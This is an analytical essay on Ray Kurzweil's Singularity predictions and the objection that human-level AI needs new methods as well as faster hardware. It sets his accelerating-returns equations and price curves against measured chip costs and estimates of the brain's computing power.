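# Kurzweil's Singularity thesis and the objection that machines need a qualitative leap to match human intelligence

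## Kurzweil's claim and the objection to it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has argued since the 1980s that machines will match human intelligence and then far surpass it. He expects them to match it by 2029. By about 2045, he expects technical change to be so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he calls that period the Singularity. His argument relies heavily on the growth of computing, as the same money buys more calculation each year. Many critics accept that computing is growing but reject his conclusion. Their objection, called the qualitative-gap objection, is that human intelligence needs something different in kind from speed and memory, and that growth in computing alone does not produce it.

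### The books and the two dates

In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, Kurzweil, an inventor, explains that most inventors fail because the world is not ready for their invention when they finish it, so he began to track how fast computing and related technologies were improving. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) narrowed that to 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) makes the case most fully and dates the Singularity to 2045. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) offered a theory of how the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, recognises patterns, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) restated the 2029 and 2045 dates.

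Kurzweil has not changed these dates since. When the radio programme Science Friday asked him in 2024 about 2045, he said he was "sticking with that prediction". He called 2045 "a conservative estimate" in a Barcelona talk in March 2025, transcribed on the website LifeArchitect as *Ray Kurzweil*. His latest statement of the dates seems to come from a January 2026 episode of the *Moonshots* podcast. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" for AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual current term for human-level AI). Elon Musk had predicted 2026, but Kurzweil thought people would not be convinced that year, might be in 2027 or 2028, and would all accept it by 2029.

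The definition of human-level AI has meanwhile become more demanding. In 2005 Kurzweil's marker was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. By October 2024, in a conversation also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he agreed with the podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, that a machine must match or exceed all humans at whatever they can do, not just a typical human. TeamDay likewise reports a definition that requires expertise across thousands of fields. A system could hold a convincing conversation and still fall short of the best surgeon or mathematician, so any verdict on the 2029 date depends on the definition used.

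Diamandis also asked why the Singularity would not come until 2045 if machines equal people in 2029 and keep doubling in power. Kurzweil answered that by the Singularity he means the point at which people have merged with their machines and multiplied their own intelligence a millionfold. The figure has varied more than the date. In Kurzweil's *So what is the singularity?* (2005), a short dialogue that explains the book, the machine intelligence created in 2045 is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In the 2026 podcast, according to TeamDay's quotations, he also said that the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. Taken literally, that would put the Singularity in the mid-2030s.

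Other people now use "singularity" for something that has already begun. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, and that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic have made similar announcements. They mostly mean that AI has started to drive change faster than people can follow. Kurzweil's sense includes the merger of humans and machines, which nobody thinks has happened.

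Kurzweil describes growth so fast that it would look like a sudden break to people whose minds have stayed as they are, but he grants that the rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a value grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and the growth he describes has no such point. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity less carefully, as "an unmistakable break".

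### The thesis in five steps

Kurzweil's 2005 book also covers nanotechnology, ageing and the fate of the universe, but its argument about machine intelligence can be summarised in five claims.

1. The computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that the increases themselves keep getting bigger. Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year, which gives a factor of roughly a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty.
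2. The brain does a finite amount of computing. Kurzweil's figure for a working equivalent of all its regions is 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), or ten thousand trillion. He notes that some estimates are a hundred times lower.
3. Machines will reach that amount. He expected supercomputers to get there around 2010 and a thousand-dollar computer by 2020.
4. Researchers will find the software. His route is reverse engineering the brain: working out its methods by scanning and modelling it, then running those methods on computers. He expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.
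5. Machines will then pass humans, because they will combine what people do well with the speed, the memory and the ease of copying that computers already have.

The last of these explains why Kurzweil thinks machines will pass through human level quickly. Signals travel at about a hundred metres per second in the brain and at close to the speed of light in a machine, a ratio that Kurzweil puts at three million to one or more. A computer recalls billions of facts exactly. Machines can also transfer what they have learned to one another. Kurzweil's example in the talk from about 2001 is that he cannot download his knowledge of French to a listener, whereas a machine could. He supposed that a human-level machine might get through a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days and then pass it on to other machines. Machines that can do engineering can also work on their own design, which Kurzweil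 argues leads to the Singularity.

Steps one to three are about hardware, and anyone can check them by counting. Step four is a different sort of claim, about algorithms. An algorithm is an exact list of instructions for solving a problem, and software is algorithms written so that a computer can run them. Finding one name in an alphabetical directory of a million may take a million looks when reading from the first page. Opening the book in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating takes about twenty. A chip a thousand times faster would speed up both methods, but somebody would still have to think of the second. Critics of step four worry that intelligence may depend on a great many such ideas, most of which nobody has had yet.

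### The objection in Kurzweil's own words

Kurzweil set out the objection himself in the chapter of the 2005 book that answers his critics. He writes that a common challenge to human-level AI "begins by distinguishing between quantitative and qualitative trends". On this view, memory, processor speed and communications bandwidth are growing exponentially, but the methods and algorithms are not. Kurzweil calls the challenge "a significant one". He had put it more bluntly in the earlier talk, saying that people accept that the fast computers will come but doubt that anyone will know what to run on them, and that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator".

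Kurzweil considers hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, as his timetable shows. He expected supercomputers to have the capacity by about 2010 and the software to arrive some fifteen years later, and he predicted that machines would pass the Turing test only once both were in place. He says in the 2005 dialogue that the hardware requirement had been controversial in 1999 but no longer was: "Now the controversy is focused on the algorithms." Some sceptics have read him as relying more on hardware. The economist John Quiggin, in a 2005 review that he reposted in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, mentions progress in both microelectronics and software but treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to the argument. His new subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The criticism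 fits some forecasters but fits Kurzweil poorly, since his date for human-level AI was twenty-four years off in 2005 and is three years off now.

A better objection is that Kurzweil calls human-level AI inevitable while agreeing that the software still has to be discovered. He can hold both views because he treats discovery as another exponential trend. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that knowledge of how the brain works was growing at a similar pace. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with every year for the price-performance of processors. The productivity estimate adds little support, because it measures how fast programmers write familiar kinds of program, not how close anyone is to writing a kind that nobody yet knows how to write. His case therefore depends mostly on brain science,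 and on whether understanding accumulates the way transistors do. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought Kurzweil was simply assuming that the software would be found, and Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later argued that natural systems get harder to understand as we learn more about them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a famous short version of the objection in 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum* asked a number of scientists and technologists about the Singularity. He answered that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in one, and that sheer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Kurzweil already accepts that hardware alone is not enough. The remark counts against his thesis only if the plan for step four is flawed, which Pinker does not discuss there.

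### What "something different in kind" might be

People who agree with Pinker can hold quite different versions of the objection, and evidence that would refute one version may not affect another.

The missing-method version is the claim that human-level intelligence needs new algorithms or scientific insights, which faster hardware does not supply. It is an objection to step four. Someone who holds it can accept the first three steps, and even that machines will one day reach human level, while disputing Kurzweil's dates and his confidence. The claim is empirical, and it becomes weaker if researchers find the missing methods or if machines reach human level with existing ones.

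The in-principle version of the objection is the much stronger claim that no computer program, however fast, can have what human minds have. If this is right, step four is impossible, because there is no such program for researchers to find. The objection usually casts doubt on step two as well, because counting the brain's calculations per second assumes that calculation is the part of the brain's work that matters for thought. The best-known example is the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program can never amount to understanding.

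If the objection is that machines lack an ability, such as proving a new theorem, a machine can refute it by doing that thing. But if the objection is that they lack understanding or consciousness, no performance could refute it, even though all five steps might come true as statements about what machines can do. Kahn notes that some AI researchers think machine consciousness is approaching, while others hold that consciousness is exclusively biological. Kurzweil expects machines whose claims to have feelings will be as convincing as a person's, but he does not think science can settle whether those claims are true. He said in his talk that any test would have philosophical assumptions built into it.

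Defenders of the threshold reply answer the objection by arguing that enough added quantity itself produces a change in quality, so the two are less separate than the critics suppose. The reply mainly concerns the move from step three to step four, because if it is right, some of the software may come with the scale and need no separate discovery. Kurzweil sometimes reasons this way. He attributes the greater cognitive ability of humans over their primate ancestors partly to a larger cerebral cortex, and he accuses Searle of making the program in his thought experiment look far simpler than it would have to be. In the same talk, he said that a video-game character that talks about its feelings convinces no one because its software is a million times simpler than a brain. But for step four he wanted to use the brain's own methods rather than rely on scale.

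The reply became far more important with the rise of the artificial neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain tissue and made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes a new number on. These strengths are set by training rather than by hand. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Programmers write the training procedure, but the network's skills come from the training itself, and a larger network with more training may acquire skills that nobody planned. For programs like these, the hardware steps and the software step are hard to separate, since computing power is part of what produces the software.

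This does not make the threshold reply true in general. A pocket calculator that runs a billion times faster is still a calculator. A large enough lump of uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction that a small one can't, but no amount of lead will do so. A defender of the missing-method version can therefore accept that an increase in quantity sometimes produces a qualitative change, and still question whether anyone has found a method that would reach human intelligence if scaled up.

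## How Kurzweil gets from faster chips to a brain's worth of computing

Kurzweil explains why computing keeps getting cheaper with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explained that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He counts technology as such a process, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, and better computers shorten that work. A successful process also attracts money, which speeds it up further, and when one method reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects another to replace it. He uses the law to predict when a thousand dollars will buy as much computing power as a human brain has, which requires a growth curve for computing and an estimate of the brain's capacity.

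### The equations behind the law

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the theory into a small model. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a fixed cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers is proportional to this knowledge, and that the knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers:

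V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W grows over time. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, as money does at compound interest. The solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. W doubles every 0.69/(c₁c₂) years, and V doubles with it.

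A fixed doubling time did not match Kurzweil's data. By his count, the computing that a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He therefore added N, the resources that society spends on computing, and assumed that N also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both the power of each computer and the amount spent:

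dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is double-exponential growth because the percentage growth rate of W, c₁c₂N, itself grows exponentially. Each doubling of W therefore takes less time than the one before.

Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate innovations in chip design multiply one another's effects rather than add. That is a reasonable defence of V = c₁W, which relates computing power to knowledge, but it does not support dW/dt = c₂V, which gives the rate at which knowledge grows. If discoveries get harder, so that this rate is proportional only to the square root of computing power, then W grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. More generally, if dW/dt is proportional to Wᵃ, growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. Above 1, W becomes infinite in a finite time, and below 1 it grows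 more slowly than any exponential. Kurzweil works through the case above 1 but sets it aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He does not work through the case below 1, which is the one his critics have in mind.

The assumption is somewhat plausible for chips, since chip designers depend on computers for nearly everything they do. But Kurzweil also says that the formulas are similar for other kinds of progress, "including our knowledge of human intelligence", which he calls a primary source of the software of intelligence. Someone who holds the missing-method version of the objection can accept the derivation for chips but reject this extension, since faster computers don't necessarily bring insights into intelligence any sooner.

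### The forecast and the prices

Kurzweil then fitted a double-exponential curve to twentieth-century machines. Its constants come from the data and not from the equations. If S is the number of cps that $1,000 buys, the curve is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. For 1900 the outer exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second (cps). For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.5, so the outer exponent is 16.0, which gives 10¹⁶ cps, Kurzweil's figure for a human brain. For 2026 the curve gives 10¹⁷ cps. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.88 years in 2026. Kurzweil also read from the curve that one cent would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the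 computing of ten billion brains around 2049.

He was not entirely consistent about these dates. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he still gave 2020 as the date for the thousand-dollar computer. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the main text of the 2005 book puts 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000 in the early 2030s, several years later than the curve in the appendix.

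Actual computing per dollar has fallen far behind the curve. The research group Epoch AI tracks the chips that companies buy for AI and measures their performance in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, that is about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. The curve's value for the same date is more than a thousand times higher. Google's TPU v6e, the best value among these chips, provides only about 2 × 10¹⁴. Inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two of the gap, and Epoch's figures overstate performance per dollar because they use peak speeds from specification sheets and leave out the cost of the server.

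The kind of calculation doesn't explain the gap either. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil noted that his projections for the years after 2000 assumed the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought would cost at least a hundred times less than those of an ordinary processor. Low-precision arithmetic on AI chips is close to what he had in mind. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on the book's twentieth anniversary, finds that by Kurzweil's own data the best machines of 2023 fell short of the forecast by a factor of about a hundred.

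Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper after 2005, but the rate of improvement did not accelerate as Kurzweil's curve required. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. Kurzweil's chart ends in 2023, by which time his earlier curve required a factor of about 220,000. For AI chips bought between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI finds a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. For ordinary processors, its *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an earlier estimate of 2.32 years. These series measure somewhat different things, but all of them are slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2005, and his curve required the doubling time to keep shrinking from there.

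This is a problem for Kurzweil's model as well as his forecast. If the percentage growth rate is c₁c₂N, then doubling the money spent should double the rate of improvement. By Epoch's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold in under three years, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Price-performance improved by 91% in 2025, up from 23% in 2024, but Epoch attributes the jump to one new generation of Nvidia chips, and the average over the whole period is still slower than Kurzweil's rate for 2005. AI chips are only part of what he meant by N, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that each further improvement costs more than the last, which his equations leave out.

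At Epoch's rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2037, fourteen years after Kurzweil's date. The delay matters much more for 2045, because his curve was supposed to be steepest there. He forecast a billionfold lead over all human intelligence for that year, which by his figures means 10³⁵ cps. At the start of 2045, $1,000 would buy about 10²⁴ cps on his curve, but about 2 × 10¹⁷ at Epoch's rate. At Epoch's price, 10³⁵ cps would cost 5 × 10²⁰ dollars, millions of times what the world economy now produces in a year. AI might speed up chip design, as Kurzweil's feedback loop implies, but the trend in prices no longer supports the 2045 figure by itself.

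### Five technologies and the charge of selective data

The usual objection to extending an exponential is that growth eventually reaches a limit. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply until they run short of food, so a graph of their numbers forms an S-curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he claims that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so that successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

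Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors, which work differently from vacuum tubes, replaced them after engineers had spent the 1950s shrinking the tubes and could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. The chips in Epoch's record are still integrated circuits, although many now come with memory stacked in layers, so the fifth technology has lasted longer than he expected and the sixth has only partly arrived.

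In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of "stacking the deck" with data that fit his thesis, and showed how easily someone could do the same for the opposite conclusion. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and predict the end of space exploration. Lanier also pointed to real trends that stopped, such as dinosaurs growing larger in a sort of arms race. He also made the qualitative-gap objection, giving the example that computer science need not improve as fast as computers do.

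Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines to the graph makes the trend clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from around 1901 had better price-performance than those of 2001. His answer holds for computing hardware over the century that he and the roboticist Hans Moravec measured. Moravec had compiled his own list of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997, and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) found the same upward bend, with doubling times shrinking from two years in the postwar period to one year in the late 1990s.

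The answer works less well for Kurzweil's broader graphs, which run from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion to modern inventions. Anyone can add a machine to the hardware graph because calculations per second have a definition, but nobody has a rule for deciding which events in the history of life count as milestones. Someone who remembers recent events in more detail than ancient ones will list more of them, which makes change appear to accelerate. Kurzweil's argument about hardware does not depend on these broader graphs.

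The physicist Theodore Modis accepted much of the record but thought Kurzweil had fitted the wrong curve to it. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth follows the logistic function, the simplest S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The rate of growth is αX(1 − X/M), so it depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much room is left. When X is small compared with M, 1 − X/M is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Early data alone therefore can't show whether growth is logistic or exponential. By Modis's calculation, the two curves differ by 15% only once growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling.

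Kurzweil relied on a chain of S-curves, and Modis replied that such chains are part of a larger S-curve that also flattens. Modis also found that a logistic curve fitted the growth of the United States economy about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential did. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that he had made the point about S-curves himself, and that economic output and numbers of internet users do not measure information technology. He said the proper measure was calculations per second per constant dollar, which had not slowed down. He estimated that the physical limits on computing still allowed it to improve by a factor of trillions.

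Modis is right that some larger ceiling must exist, and Kurzweil does not deny it. They disagree about how far away it is, and Modis's prediction about this failed. From cases such as oil production and transistor counts, he concluded that a trend at the stage Kurzweil described could grow by a factor of at most 14 before levelling off, and he applied this limit to any variable that might contribute to a Singularity. Computing per dollar grew about 11,200-fold between 2005 and Kurzweil's latest book. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100, which came out in 2016. Kurzweil's statement that growth in computing per dollar had not slowed now also looks wrong, but a longer doubling time does not mean that growth has reached a ceiling.

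In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the two curves against milestones in the history of the universe. The exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033. This test has Lanier's problem, because Modis had to judge that nothing in those years was important enough to count, and a historian looking back at the rise of neural networks might judge differently.

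### Estimates of the brain

Predicting when brain-level hardware will arrive requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, as well as a price curve. Researchers can't measure this directly, as they can a chip's speed, so they have used indirect methods, and their results differ by a factor of many millions.

Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that scaled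 by the number of neurons instead of volume and came out ten times lower.

This method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina. It also assumes that an efficient program can reproduce what a large group of neurons does without simulating each one, since 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain is only 1,000 per neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. As a check, he compared his estimate with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power he ascribed to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent way to measure how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

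Kurzweil counted connections. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* uses 10¹⁶ for what he calls functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without reproducing every cell. For a simulation that includes the important irregularities of each neuron and connection, he gives a much larger figure:

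10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ cps

By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his own estimate to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. The change is easy to defend, since he had acknowledged in 2005 that some estimates were that low. It also puts his forecast nearly back on schedule. The price of computing in 2023 missed his target by a factor of about a hundred, and he then lowered the target by about that much. With the new figure, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of operations in about 2026, three years later than he had predicted.

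The most careful survey of the question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He consulted more than thirty experts and measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). (These differ slightly from Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) His main method was to estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks, which gave him a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can imitate, as Moravec had done, but gave those results less weight.

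Carlsmith used physics to estimate an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that either. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, though he found others like it persuasive. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He describes these as personal judgements on a question where neuroscientists have no consensus.

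Some people prefer the top of that range. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, who thought the figure was, if anything, too low and concluded that such a machine was unachievable this century. The table converts the main estimates into costs at Epoch's average price for 16-bit operations at the end of 2025. The dates assume that Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years continues, which is less certain for later dates.

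| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost in chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 would buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Kurzweil's figure by 2024 | 10¹⁴ | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 | 2032 |
| Kurzweil's functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | $110,000 | 2037 |
| Kurzweil's detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | $110 million | 2054 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | $11 billion | 2066 |

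Kurzweil has always said that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ adds about eight and a half years on his own curve, but seventeen at the measured rate. An error in the estimate therefore causes twice the delay he expected, though even the high estimates only delay a $1,000 computer that matches the brain by decades.

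### How much one neuron does

Much of the disagreement is about how complicated a single neuron is. An artificial neuron only does a simple sum. A pyramidal neuron, one of the main cell types of the cortex, receives its inputs through branching fibres called dendrites, where signals can interact before they reach the cell body. If these interactions matter for thought, an estimate of the brain's computing power that treats each neuron as one simple unit will be much too low.

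Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the difference. They fed varied patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron and trained an artificial neural network to predict its output. The network needed seven layers, each passing its results to the next, to imitate the neuron accurately. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) gives the range as five to eight layers. ELSC, the researchers' institute, estimates in *In the Spotlight* that imitating one biological neuron takes around 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. Human neurons may need even larger networks, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitate them less accurately than they imitate rat neurons.

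The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, and runs in one-millisecond steps. Using each number once per step, for one multiplication and one addition, takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives a rough estimate for the whole brain of 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith thought a slightly lower figure had less than a 10% chance of being too low.

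There are good reasons to think this figure is far too high. Many of the brain's neurons, including most of those in the cerebellum, are much smaller and simpler than a large pyramidal cell. The same study notes that the imitation is nearly as accurate with four layers as with seven, and its own version of the network had 31 million adjustable numbers, mainly because it used shorter time steps. The network's size therefore depends partly on the experimenters' choices. Most importantly, Beniaguev and colleagues imitated everything a simulated neuron does, whether or not the brain uses it. A program that reproduces a pocket calculator down to the voltage in each transistor needs vastly more computing than one that only does the arithmetic.

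The experiment undermines claims that a network with as many units as the brain has neurons would match the brain. It doesn't support the idea that neurons do something computers cannot, since an ordinary neural network learned to imitate one. If a neuron is worth hundreds of artificial units, matching the brain takes more computing than Moravec allowed for, but this is a difference in quantity.

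### What brain-level hardware leaves open

Carlsmith reports that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer in operation by 2020, cost about $1 billion and has a capacity of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, forty times Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. Such capacity has since become much easier to buy. Epoch's figures imply that a single Nvidia H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, enough to match a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate. All the chips in Epoch's record for the last quarter of 2025 perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations per second. That would be enough for five million brains at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, or about five hundred at 10¹⁹.

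Kurzweil was right that machines would reach the brain's capacity, on all but the highest estimates of that capacity, but wrong about when that much computing would cost $1,000. The price mattered less than he and Moravec assumed. In 1998, Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when ordinary humans were so plentiful, and that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. He foresaw that big computers would train programs and smaller machines would run the copies, but he didn't expect companies to spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on the chips.

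Besides processing speed, a computer needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, or its processor sits idle much of the time. Carlsmith warns that his estimates don't show which actual computers could match a brain. He also assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle do any cognitive task a brain can. People who hold the in-principle version of the objection reject that assumption, so for them the figures in the table measure the wrong thing. The table also does little to answer the missing-method version, because all the estimates assume that the right software exists.

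Training a neural network also takes far more computing than running it. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith gives as an example uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A fairer comparison for training is everything a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is about 10²⁴ operations. This leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, which Kurzweil tries to put an upper limit on using the size of the human genome.

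Companies seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, but chip sales give an idea of what was possible in 2026. One per cent of the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, worth about $600 million, would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days at a third of their peak speed. That is more than a hundred times the thirty-year total for a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the leading companies could afford considerably more. If 10¹⁵ is about right, a lack of computing does not easily explain what people still do better than the machines of 2026, and a critic can reasonably suspect that the brain learns by a better method. If the true figure is 10¹⁹, the thirty-year total rises to 10²⁸, and a defender of Kurzweil can still say that the machines were trained with less computation than a brain performs in thirty years.

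## Where the software was to come from

Well before any computer matched the brain's processing power, critics doubted that anyone would know what software to run on one. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a belief he found common among technologists, that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He accepted that hardware was getting exponentially better. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, and that it was reasonable to wonder whether such a machine could do what his brain did. But he argued that programmers didn't seem to write much better software as computers got faster, and he called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

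Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster and its disk far larger, but the job ran overnight. Part of the reason is that many algorithms need more than twice the work to handle twice the data. If the work grows as the square of the data, and the data and the processor's speed both double, the job takes 2²/2, or twice as long. After ten such doublings the processor is about a thousand times faster and the job takes about a thousand times longer. Lanier also blamed the connection to the disk, which had improved more slowly than the disk itself, and the old code that piles up in large programs. Above all, he thought software was brittle, because one wrong instruction can stop a whole program.

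Lanier asked whether this unwieldiness comes only from human error or is intrinsic to software. He offered evolution as a hint that it might be intrinsic. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If the parts of a system that change fast can only change a little, a learning program on a fast computer might never become very different. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome all these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". This is an early statement of the missing-method version of the objection.

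The laptop example is weaker than it looks. Within a few years, operating systems were indexing each file as its owner saved it, so nobody had to wait overnight. As Lanier would have predicted, this took a better method rather than a faster chip, but the method was not hard to find. Brittleness is the more serious complaint, and it applies mainly to programs that people write line by line. A neural network spreads its skills over many connection strengths, so a small change to a few of them usually makes little difference to the output. Lanier wrote that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", but neural networks are statistical and avoid much of this problem.

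### Evidence that software improves

Kurzweil replied in the 2005 book that software was improving too. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training on the user's voice and could not handle continuous speech. By 2000, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. This comparison mixes gains in software with gains in hardware, because the computers of 2000 were also much faster. Kurzweil's estimate that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years relies largely on his own projects, in which three or four people did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people over a year.

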